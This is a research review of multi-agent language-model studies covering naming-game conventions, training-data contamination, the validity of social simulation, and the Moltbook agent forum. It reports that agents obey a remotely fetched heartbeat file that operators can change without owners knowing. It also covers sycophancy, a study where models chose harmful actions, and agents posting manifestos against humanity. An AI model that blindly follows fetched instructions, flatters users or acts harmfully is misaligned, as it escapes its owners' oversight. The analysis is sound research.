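The complaint about pruning has some basis, since the reply defends the rule as part of the standard game and doesn't deny using it. But the original article describes pruning only for the theoretical model. Its language-model agents choose from the full pool each time and can see their last five rounds. After one match, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated the successful letter in at least 99 percent of cases, so forcing repetition in the code would have changed little. Repetition within a pair is also easier to explain than agreement between pairs that have settled on different letters, which the code doesn't explain.

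Later experiments hard-coded less of the process. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), a language model decides whether the listener accepts a word, although the software still cuts the list to that word if it does. The listener sometimes rejects a word it already has, or accepts a new one and drops all its others, and neither can happen under the standard rule. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) also removed the rewards, and a group of 24 GPT-4o agents still moved from equivalent labels towards one of them.

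Barrie and Törnberg clearly showed that models recognise the game. Showing that this recognition drives their behaviour is harder, because the prompt explains that matching is rewarded. A player who had never heard of coordination games could work out from that explanation that repeating a successful letter makes sense.

A test in the supplement to the original article is also evidence against memory of the literature as the main cause. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave the base version of Llama 3.1 a choice between two random strings. After one match, it repeated the successful string 47 percent of the time for one string and 69 percent for the other. The post-trained version repeated a successful letter almost every time. Both versions had the same pretraining, and so the same exposure to writing about the naming game. The comparison is imperfect because the labels differed and base models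 follow instructions less reliably, but it suggests that exposure to the literature is not enough to produce the strategy.

The committed-minority results are weaker evidence than the reply claims. They do rule out a fixed script in which agents keep the winning letter forever. But a model could have learned a more flexible rule from its training data, such as using whatever letter recent partners have used. Agents following that rule would converge on one letter, and they would also switch if they kept meeting a committed minority that used another. Models may also have learned about tipping points from published research.

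The preferences of particular models are much harder to explain by what the models have read. It's hard to think of a paper that could have taught Llama 3.1 to prefer M to Q. Flint et al. made the point more generally by recording how likely a single model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory of recent rounds. They then replaced the language models with simple simulated agents that drew their choices from these tables, and the simulated groups closely matched the real ones. The group's result therefore follows from how a single agent responds to its last few rounds, and the agent doesn't need to know how the game ends. However, the tables can't show where the model got those responses.

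### Changing the game to catch a remembered answer

Barrie and Törnberg wanted a game that was not in any model's training data. An easier alternative is to change the payoffs in a famous experiment so that the published result is no longer the profitable one. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, using twelve open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

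In the ultimatum game, a player who rejects an offer normally gets nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the total. Bin Tareaf had the players divide 100 points and gave the responder 40 for rejecting, so refusing any offer below 40 earned more points. The only model that set its threshold at 40 was also the only one in the group trained for step-by-step reasoning. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. It lost points by moving to the human threshold, which looks very much like a remembered result.

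The same model behaved similarly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or betray each other. People tend to betray more in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation was always the better choice. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but betrayed its partner in 32 percent of the final rounds.

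The naming game gave a different result once Bin Tareaf corrected its design. At first, every agent saw the same ten names in the same order. With five of the models, all of the first twenty meetings ended in a match on the first name in the list, as if the agents had memorised the outcome and were not negotiating. When each agent got its own shuffled list, groups running on these models took between 75 and 129 meetings to agree instead of 50, the earliest point at which the software could detect agreement. They still settled on the same name. The agents evidently shared a preference for that name but had to negotiate to agree on it.

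A model's ability to name the experiment when asked did not predict its behaviour in any of the games. This weakens the case for using recognition as a test of contamination, at least in these small models. Bin Tareaf also rewarded agents for mismatching and reports that the formation of conventions "is not reversed". If agents keep agreeing when they lose points for it, they can't simply be working out the best move from the scores. Copying what they have just seen would explain their behaviour better.

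Contamination thus looks like a serious problem for games with a famous numerical answer and a much smaller one for the naming game, which is roughly what Flint Ashery and colleagues argued. Their opponents were right that contamination is a danger in general. Neither side has tested for it in current frontier models, whose training data is more likely to include the exchange itself.

### A remembered result and an absorbed norm

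Both sides were arguing about what models had learned from research, whereas the learned-norm explanation concerns what they learned from ordinary people. A model might join a pile-on because it was trained on studies of online harassment, or because it was trained on thousands of threads in which commenters turned on someone. Both kinds of learning happen in pretraining, but they should show up in different places.

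If agents are remembering a study, it should influence them most when their situation resembles it, and they should reproduce the published figure even when the incentives have changed, as in the ultimatum game. An agent that has absorbed a norm should follow it in ordinary conversation too. Its behaviour should also vary with the audience, since people behave differently among friends, colleagues and strangers.

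Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, explain how an agent could acquire such a norm. People often go along with a group because its members can praise, mock or exclude them, and they write about this constantly. A model trained on their writing may act as if fitting in mattered to it, although no one it interacts with can reward or punish it. Anagnou and Salge call this an "emulated regularity", because the social pressure that maintained it came from the human communities that wrote the text.

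Their main example is conformity. Zhu and colleagues showed models a list of other participants who had all given the same wrong answer, and many models abandoned a correct answer they had given when asked alone. This design resembles Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, so contamination is a possible explanation here too. Bito and colleagues had models vote in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer, and varied the social setting. The models conformed more when the ballot carried their name, when the vote would count in a performance review, or when they would keep working with the same colleagues. Five of the six models tested showed this sensitivity to how others might react. This result fits an absorbed norm better than memory of a single finding, though conformity research has also covered the effect of a public vote.

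Anagnou and Salge point out that the naming game can't answer this question because the experimenter supplies the motive, telling agents in the prompt to collect points, which they earn by matching. The experiment shows that agents can maintain a convention when given a reason, but not which conventions they would form for reasons of their own.

Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the game with strings of six random characters, which made it a better test of copying, and the groups still converged. The agents must have taken their choice of string from one another or from some quirk of the model, not from any forum custom.

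In large groups, the quirk can determine which word the agents agree on. Flint et al. found that above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size depends on the model and the words. It was two agents for Llama with the pair "short" and "tall", and around ten thousand simulated agents for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Anagnou and Salge don't count such an outcome as a norm, because a norm could have turned out differently in a similar group. On a forum with thousands of accounts running on one model, apparent social agreement could therefore be the model's preference, magnified by copying.

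### Standing in for people

The exchange was part of a wider argument about whether agents can replace human subjects. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies in which interacting agents represented people. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective checks, such as whether judges found the agents believable, and 15 of those used no other kind. Most studies reported a single run, although the same model can behave differently each time.

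Researchers usually built simulations of social media to find out how a ranking rule or some other feature changes what users do, but then tested whether the posts read like human posts. SimReddit's judges, for instance, could not have noticed that the length of each thread was random. In the published version of their review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg say that researchers should at least test the outcome or mechanism that the simulation is meant to explain, compare it with data from people, and report several runs.

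Both critics accept simulation as a method and built the 500-agent platform in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, but they argue that language models have made agents more convincing without making the results easier to check. Older simulations used simple rules that a reader could follow from cause to effect, whereas nobody can follow the billions of parameters that a language model adds.

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can overcome most of these difficulties. They cite a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted 91 percent of the variation in the average effects of 70 experiments on Americans, after a correction for measurement error. They also cite Park and colleagues, who built 1,052 agents from interviews with real people. The agents matched those people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately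 as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

Even so, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations only for pilot studies and exploration for now. They list five problems. Models give less varied answers than people do, misrepresent some groups, are too agreeable, and may fail in situations that nobody has studied. They can also reach humanlike answers by methods people don't use, which the paper calls "alienness". For example, one small model had learned to do a kind of addition with trigonometry. The paper also cites *Simulating Subjects* (2025), by its co-authors Kozlowski and Evans, which describes how models represent space and time differently from people, because they have little contact with the physical world and learn from text that isn't anchored in time.

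The successes that Anthis and colleagues cite mostly concern individual answers to a survey or an experiment. Interaction is harder to reproduce, as Bin Tareaf found with the public goods game. Four players receive 20 points each round and choose how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot returns 0.4 points to each player, so the group earns more when players contribute, even though each player would earn more by keeping their own points. People start by giving about half and then steadily give less. In the first round, eight of eleven models were close to the human level. By the tenth, none was close, and seven were giving more than at the start.

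Allowing players to fine one another widened the gap. Fines raise contributions in human groups, but they lowered contributions with four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. A researcher who checked only the opening round would have judged most of these simulations realistic, then drawn the wrong conclusion about whether fines work.

### Studying agents for their own sake

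Agents that fail as stand-ins for people can still be worth studying, because they now take part in online life themselves. Flint Ashery and colleagues took this approach from the start and wrote that they did not treat their agents as substitutes for human participants. A group of Llama 3.1 agents that drops an agreed letter for another is a poor model of a human group, but the behaviour is useful to know about for anybody who plans to run many copies of Llama 3.1 together.

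Contamination is also not a flaw in the evidence when the question is whether agents repeat human online behaviour, because learning from human text is one possible explanation for the repetition. If agents attack a newcomer because their training data was full of such attacks, the newcomer still receives the abuse. Contamination does prevent researchers from claiming that a group of agents discovered a behaviour for itself, and from using the group to learn how that behaviour first arose among people.

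Studies of this kind need their own checks, because agents in a laboratory may differ from those on a public site. Forum agents read posts instead of payoff tables, often follow an owner's instructions, and may run on several different models. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed two actions, Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 58 percentage points. The choice of model also mattered. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 percent of rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of the same size from the same developer, cooperated in all of them.

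## 2025 and 2026: which stage of training shapes how agents post

Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B had very different cooperation rates in Bin Tareaf's tests, but the models differ in both pretraining and post-training, so the tests can't show which stage caused the gap. The same problem affects any claim that agents "inherited" their behaviour from forums. For that to be true, the model must have learned the behaviour from forum text during pretraining and kept it through post-training. Researchers can check whether it was kept by comparing a base model with its tuned version, but they have to change the pretraining text to find out whether forum text taught it.

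### Base and tuned models as forum users

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine openly available models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit's r/politics. Each prompt described the interests and style of a particular user for the model to imitate. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from human ones. Its accuracy never fell below 85 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

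The base models were harder to detect than the tuned ones. Adding ten of the user's past replies and some related earlier posts to the prompt made nearly every model harder to detect. With the best settings, detection of the base models from the Llama, Mistral and Apertus families mostly fell to between 75 and 85 percent. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was no more humanlike than smaller ones.

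The comparison is only partly controlled, because Llama 3.1 8B was the only model tested in exactly matching base and tuned forms. It is also better evidence about style than about social behaviour. The settings that made replies harder to detect also moved their meaning further from what the real user had written, so a base model can match a Reddit user's style while writing something that user would not.

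Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared seven matched pairs. The models continued human conversations, including 1,024 from Reddit, eight times each. The paper treats human conversation, which a base model learns to predict, as a mixture of possible speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next message, c is the conversation so far, and z is the speaker's personality, mood, beliefs and goals. A base model in effect picks a plausible speaker and writes as that person. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the conversation, so nearly the same assistant appears in every thread.

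The measurements fit this account. Base models gave human replies about the same probability as their own, while tuned models gave their own replies a much higher probability than human ones. The base models' replies also kept more of the variety in human wording and meaning. However, the tuned models' prompt included an instruction to simulate a user, while the base models received only the transcript, so the prompt may explain part of the gap.

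Kang and colleagues also argue that post-training causes four of the five problems that Anthis and colleagues listed, all except failure in unfamiliar situations. Their experiments provide good evidence that it causes the lack of variety, but much less evidence about whether models reach their answers by humanlike methods.

A similar split appears in survey answers. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models predict human responses, finds that base models tend to be more accurate on questions that divide people, while tuned models tend to do better on questions where people agree. A population of tuned agents may therefore agree more than the people it represents, even before the agents read each other's posts.

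### How post-training could change manners

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training follows. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. If the examples are polite and the people or programs choosing between answers reject insulting ones, the model will insult less. If they choose answers that agree with the user, the model will agree more. Both changes can happen even if the developer never considered forums.

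Each effect should produce a recognisable pattern in the data. If post-training suppresses insults, the base model should continue a hostile thread with insults and the tuned version should not, even though it can still recognise an insult and write one on request. If post-training suppresses downvoting, a tuned agent should describe a post as poor when asked but not downvote it, and may even upvote it, as agents almost always do in some simulated votes. If it strengthens the habit of agreeing, the same agent should endorse a post in one run and its opposite in another. If it increases praise, agents should compliment others even in communities whose regulars mock newcomers.

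In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such traits in OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They had the model write about a cruel character and a harmless one, then subtracted its average internal activity for the harmless character from its average for the cruel one. Researchers can add the resulting direction, called a persona vector, to the model's activity to make its writing crueller. The team also computed persona vectors for sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

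Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, although the one for humour remained weak. Vectors taken from the base model still worked on the fully tuned one, so post-training had not erased the traits. Supervised fine-tuning made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness, and DPO made it harder to steer towards cruelty.

DPO also reduced the effect of the sycophancy vector, which fits poorly with the idea that post-training always makes agents more agreeable. But these figures measure how easily researchers can steer a model towards a trait, and a model that is hard to steer towards sycophancy may still flatter people unprompted.

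Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found that a different social skill developed in a comparable way during training. They tested whether models could predict where a character would look for an object that someone had moved. When the word "thinks" appeared, models tended to answer as if the character was mistaken, even when the character had watched the move. In OLMo 2, this pattern arose during pretraining. Across 17 models, instruction tuning weakened it and training for step-by-step reasoning strengthened it.

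Both studies show when in training a pattern appears, but neither identifies the documents the model learned it from. A model could learn rudeness from Reddit, novels or newspaper reports of rude people.

It is even harder to tell which stage of training makes agents agree with each other. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) tested five models by exposing agents with strong opinions to a hostile neighbour. With every model, the agents either moved towards the neighbour's opinion or didn't move. The paper argues that training for agreeableness doesn't fully explain this, because an agent that mirrors whichever neighbour it faces could still widen a split between two communities. One of the five models was Claude, which has no public base version to compare it with.

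### Adding forum text to pretraining

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the effect of forum text directly, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained copies of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on the same filtered web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 percent. They then gave the models the same post-training and scored the toxicity of their responses to two sets of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

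| Stage of training | ToxiGen prompts, no 4chan | ToxiGen prompts, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| After DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Training on 4chan data made the base model more toxic but the tuned model less toxic. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more examples of abuse forms a clearer internal representation of it, so later training can suppress it more precisely. The first half of that explanation fits an earlier experiment in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), in which filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made a model less likely to produce toxicity but worse at recognising it.

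This is causal evidence that forum text shapes behaviour, but it contradicts the simple version of the learned-norm explanation, in which more hostile threads in training mean more hostile agents. The evidence is limited because 4chan is an extreme forum, and the models trained on more of it were also trained on more text overall. The models only completed prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would join a pile-on in a thread.

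Votes on training text may matter too. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued the pretraining of four already tuned models on tweets and then repeated a short round of instruction tuning. One set of tweets was short and popular, and the other was long and had no likes, replies or reposts. The models then answered a personality questionnaire. For Llama 3 8B, the scores out of 100 were:

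| Trait | Original model | After long, unpopular tweets | After short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

The popular tweets had the worse effect, but the unpopular ones also raised the psychopathy score from almost nothing to 39.7. An equal mixture of the two produced a score of 29.4, lower than the unpopular tweets alone, so the score doesn't rise steadily with the share of popular tweets. A questionnaire is also a poor predictor of how an agent would post.

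*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), the most careful study of this kind, varied the text about AI in the training data. It compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of invented documents, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. All four then went through the same post-training and chose between acceptable and harmful actions in written scenarios.

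After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs. So a difference in pretraining can persist through post-training. The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up less harmful than the ordinary one, a reversal much like the one with 4chan. Agents on public sites often write openly as AIs, so stories about AI might affect their posts as much as old Reddit threads do.

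Testing only base models could miss effects of this sort. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), developers planted a set of values in a model during pretraining. After that stage, the model scored 52.1 percent on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3 percent, a gap that could easily be chance. After a matching form of post-training, the scores were 66.7 and 55.2 percent.

### Training tuned models on social media

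Training a finished model further on social media is much cheaper than training one from scratch. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) made 25 versions of the tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained on posts from a different cluster of similar Bluesky users. They then let agents read and reply to one another on a simulated network.

Agents running on these versions changed their opinions more often than agents running on the original model, at a rate of 0.210 compared with 0.057. When they changed, they adopted the majority view 51 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the original model.

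The two populations started with very different opinions, which makes it harder to attribute this result to a learned tendency to follow the crowd. On two of the three survey questions, all the original model's agents began with the same answer, despite having different character descriptions. When every agent agrees, any agent that changes its answer must move away from the majority, which may partly explain the original model's low figure. A fairer comparison would give both populations the same starting opinions.

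Further training can undo much of the assistant style. *OdysSim* (2026) trained models on records of human behaviour, which brought the length and formatting of replies to roughly human levels and more than halved the use of stock openings such as "I'd be happy to". Models predicted human text with similar accuracy whether they were trained from a base model or a tuned one. The paper shows that a model can learn human conversational style after post-training, but it does not show that ordinary agents' behaviour comes from forum text in pretraining.

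### What one tuned model can't show

*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) classified the emotions in about 230,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days and found anger to be the main emotion in only 63 of them. The paper attributes the mild tone to post-training. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational because no untuned agents were posting under the same conditions. Owners may have told their agents to be polite, and moderators may have removed angry posts before the researchers collected the data. The emotion analysis also excluded comments, where a pile-on would normally happen.

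Similarities to human behaviour are just as ambiguous. If a tuned agent on a copy of Reddit praises a popular post, learned norms, post-training and copying could each explain it. Running the same agent a thousand times measures more precisely how often it gives praise, but doesn't show why.

Comparing models from different companies doesn't help much in identifying which stage of training shapes how agents post, since both stages change together. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that the same procedure led to consensus with some models and lasting or growing division with others. It recommends reporting and varying the model, as a survey researcher would report who took part. Varying the model shows whether a result is general, but not which stage of training produced it.

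### The experiment that could separate them

A decisive test would start with two models of the same architecture, one pretrained with forum text and the other with the same amount of other conversational text instead, so that it still learned how people talk to each other. Both would then have identical post-training. Researchers would put the base and tuned versions of each model on the same forum with the same neutral instructions, memory and ranking rule.

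For any behaviour Y, such as the share of agents joining a pile-on, the effect of forum text at a given stage of training is:

effect(stage) = Y(with forum text, stage) − Y(without forum text, stage)

In Li and colleagues' ToxiGen results, with 10 percent 4chan text, this comes to +8.1 points for the base models and −11.4 after DPO. If the same calculation on a forum showed a clear difference between the tuned models, pretraining on forums would be part of the cause. If only the base models differed, that would mean post-training had removed the difference. If all four versions piled on equally, copying or the platform would be the more likely explanation.

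The feed needs two versions. In one, every agent reads the same prewritten threads, which measures how each model responds to identical material. In the other, agents read what their own group has written, which shows whether small differences grow. Each kind of model would also need several independent training runs, because two runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently.

A search found no published run of this experiment. Li and colleagues varied forum text and tuned the models identically, but did not put them on a forum. Tice and colleagues used the right training design, but applied it to text about AI. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues used a social network, but changed the model only after its original post-training. The DataDecide models trained without Reddit could also be a starting point, though they would still need post-training.

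Cost is an obstacle, but not a prohibitive one. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, while Li and colleagues' much smaller ones took under 200. Tice and colleagues also found that changing only the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit. If forum text works the same way, researchers could start from one partly trained model and vary only the last part of its training.

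Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford have released a more radical pair of models (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). One was trained only on English text from before 1931. The other, *talkie-web-13b-base*, has the same architecture but was trained on the modern web, to allow controlled comparisons. If the pre-1931 model chased votes or joined pile-ons, it could not have learned to do so from internet forums. A difference between the two would be harder to interpret, because the pre-1931 model's training data lacks both the web and almost a century of other writing. The developers have released a tuned version of only the pre-1931 model, so comparing the two on a forum would first require tuning both in the same way.

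## January to March 2026: Moltbook opens, and who was writing the posts

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Unlike the simulations, it was a live public site. Thousands of people brought their own agents to it, and no experimenter chose the topics or recorded which posts an agent had written by itself.

Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, had an AI assistant write all the code. According to Fortune (2026), he said he wanted his agent to do more than answer email, so the two of them built a site where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind". The site copies Reddit's layout, with topic communities called submolts, threaded comments, votes and karma. People may read it, but only agents are supposed to post.

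### How agents join and return

Most of the agents use OpenClaw, an open-source program that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the owner's computer and connects a language model to messaging apps and other tools. It also uses text files, including SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character, MEMORY.md, which keeps notes from earlier sessions, and HEARTBEAT.md, which lists tasks to repeat.

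*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how agents joined in the first days. The owner sent the agent a link to skill.md, an instruction file on Moltbook's server. The agent followed the file to download several others, register an account and send its owner a link for claiming it. The owner confirmed the claim by posting on X. The agent also added an entry to its own task list, requiring it to fetch the site's current heartbeat file and follow it whenever at least four hours had passed since its last visit.

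Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that OpenClaw by default wakes an agent every 30 minutes to go through its list. If a Moltbook visit is due, the agent follows the steps in the heartbeat file, which have it read the feed and may lead it to comment or post. On 5 February, the site shortened the wait between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. Agents download the file again at each visit, so Moltbook's operators can change what thousands of agents do without contacting their owners.

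### What the site asked agents to post

Along with commands, the instruction file listed suggestions for what agents could post: something "you helped your human with today", a request for help with a difficult task, or a discussion of life as an agent. It also included the advice to "be the friend who shows up".

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) found the phrase "my human" in 17.2 percent of posts from the site's first days and attributed it to the file. An observer who didn't know about the file might think agents had begun telling these stories spontaneously. Only 2.5 percent of posts over two weeks matched narrower phrases, such as "helped my human" or "tricky problem", so any estimate of the file's influence depends on which phrases one counts. Neither figure shows how many agents would have written such posts anyway, because there was no comparison group that hadn't read the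 file's suggestions.

Zerhoudi and colleagues came closer to a test by using archived copies of the site's instructions to compare activity before and after each change. Every posting example in the files used the community "general", and 63 percent of posts went there. Around 1 March, the site rewrote its heartbeat file to tell agents not to post "just because it's been a while". Daily posts fell from about 33,900 to 17,600. The researchers had only four days of data after the change, and posting had surged the week before, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Even so, the site's instructions probably account for much of the agents' apparent eagerness to post.

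OpenClaw's files may also have influenced the tone of the posts. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, quotes a template for SOUL.md that begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An agent that reads this has an obvious cue to reflect on its identity. Lewis checked the wording in April and July, so the January version may have been different.

### Excitement and the training-data explanation

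Screenshots of agents discussing consciousness, founding a religion and denouncing humanity spread quickly on social media. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. He later described it as a dumpster fire and warned people not to run the software.

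Willison enjoyed the site and found useful technical tips there, but he called much of the talk about consciousness "the expected science fiction slop". In The New York Times on 2 February, he said that the agents were playing out science fiction scenarios from their training data. The Economist suggested the same day that the agents were probably reproducing the many social media exchanges in their training data. Fortune likewise described the agents as mimicking Reddit and other forums.

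These are all learned-norm explanations, but they differ on which texts the norms came from. A model could learn how an AI talks about itself from stories about thinking machines, and how to answer a stranger from Reddit threads. Willison's version is plausible, because Tice and colleagues showed that text about AI in pretraining can still affect a model's behaviour after post-training. But the commentators had no comparison between models trained on different texts, and the instructions could explain many of the same posts.

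Lewis argues that the agents' reflective tone probably came from the OpenClaw template, because people who discuss philosophy online mostly argue with each other, though this is only an impression of forums. The evidence is firmer for posts that accurately described Moltbook itself. No major model had been trained on text about the site by then, so the agents must have taken those details from the files and posts they were reading.

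### Seventeen thousand owners

On 31 January, 404 Media reported that an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. The security company Wiz found that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. People could also post without an agent, as Wired journalist Reece Rogers did by copying the commands that agents use.

Most registered agents never posted, which limits what we can infer about the posts from the ratio of owners to agents. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 20,894 agents with at least one post on 2 February, out of about 1.6 million registered, or roughly one in 77. Many owners may have run a single working agent while a few registered accounts in bulk.

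Some accounts did work together. Li found that four of them had written 131,399 comments, 32 percent of those collected up to 5 February. They posted nearly all of these on a single day, and when two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four to one operator, although their comments were more varied than usual, which could mean there were several operators. Someone reading one of those threads could have mistaken the comments for a sudden burst of interest from the community.

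### Measuring how regularly an account posts

Li tried to separate agents that post on a timer from agents whose owners prompt them, using only the times of their posts. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap:

CoV = s / m, where s = √(Σ(g_i − m)² / n)

Here the g_i are the gaps, n is the number of gaps and m is their average. Dividing by m makes it possible to compare an hourly poster with a daily one. Suppose two agents each post five times in 16 hours:

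| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Posting times | 00:00, 04:00, 08:30, 12:00, 16:00 | 08:00, 08:30, 09:00, 10:00, 00:00 |
| Gaps in hours | 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 |
| Average gap | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Standard deviation | 0.35 hours | 5.8 hours |
| CoV | 0.09 | 1.44 |

Li treats a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Agent A looks like a program running on a four-hour timer, while Agent B's owner seems to have used it in the morning and again at midnight.

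The results changed considerably between the first version of the paper, which Li dated 7 February, and the second, dated 12 February.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts needed to classify an account | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 of 22,020 | 9,838 of 55,932 |
| Regular (below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Mixed (0.5 to 1) | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Irregular (above 1) | 36.8% | 54.8% |

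In the first version, irregular accounts were also more likely to have owners with no followers on X, and their posts scored higher for signs of human involvement, such as promotion. Neither pattern was significant in the second version. The main remaining check on the method was an outage at the start of February.

### Why an automated agent can look irregular

An agent's timing can be irregular because it responds when another agent mentions it, stops when its owner's laptop shuts down, or wakes on schedule and decides not to post. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, the CoV of its gaps is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half its visits has a CoV of about 0.71, which is in the mixed range. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits.

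Moltbook's change of timer could raise a fully automated agent's CoV even further. An agent that posts exactly every four hours for two days, then every half hour for a day, has a CoV of 1.17, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced.

The outage could have the same effect. Li reports that it lasted 44 hours and describes removing only gaps shorter than a second. If the outage stayed in the data, an agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score 1.5.

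This weakens the main check. After the outage, owners had to reconnect their agents because the site had reset every access key. Li reports that 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, and concludes that human-run accounts came back first. But any account that had also posted before the outage would have a long gap in its record, and that gap alone could make it look irregular. Elsewhere, the paper says that timer-driven agents resumed first. Its dates for the outage are nearly 68 hours apart, not 44, and it counts 101 comments from the four linked accounts on a day when the site was supposedly offline.

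Some irregular accounts were plainly automated. Among the 100 busiest agents still active in early March, Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 99 as irregular, with median gaps between actions of under four minutes. One had performed 58,995 actions at a median gap of 0.012 seconds, far faster than anyone can type. A regular account could also be mistaken for an autonomous one, since an owner can schedule ready-made text to appear every four hours.

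Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, looked for the timer in site-wide activity and found no dominant four-hour rhythm in the first week. This result is also inconclusive, because agents that joined at different times would wake at different times, and their combined activity could look smooth even if each kept to its schedule.

### Where the viral stories began

For each of six viral stories, Li found the earliest post containing certain keywords, checked the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the subject was before and after the outage.

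| Story | First author's timing | Fall in share of posts | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human origin |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Human origin |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
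| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

Li emphasises that none of the stories began with a clearly autonomous account, but this is weak evidence that people started them. Only four of the first authors could be classified, and only 15.3 percent of all classified accounts were regular, so four accounts picked at random would include no regular one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

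Crustafarianism, a mock religion about crustaceans and moulting, appeared on 29 January with an announcement that 63 "Prophet seats" remained. Li thinks the absurd tone and precise number suggest a human author, but language models can write parody too. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, provided better evidence of human involvement in the viral material. He found that several widely shared screenshots either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site.

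The first manifesto against humanity came from an account with a CoV of 0.88. Li left its origin open in the first version, but attributed it to people in the second because such posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 percent of the total after the outage. That fall doesn't establish that people wrote them, since posts about "my human" also fell steeply and Li attributes those to the platform. The novelty of the manifestos may have worn off, or other posts may have displaced them.

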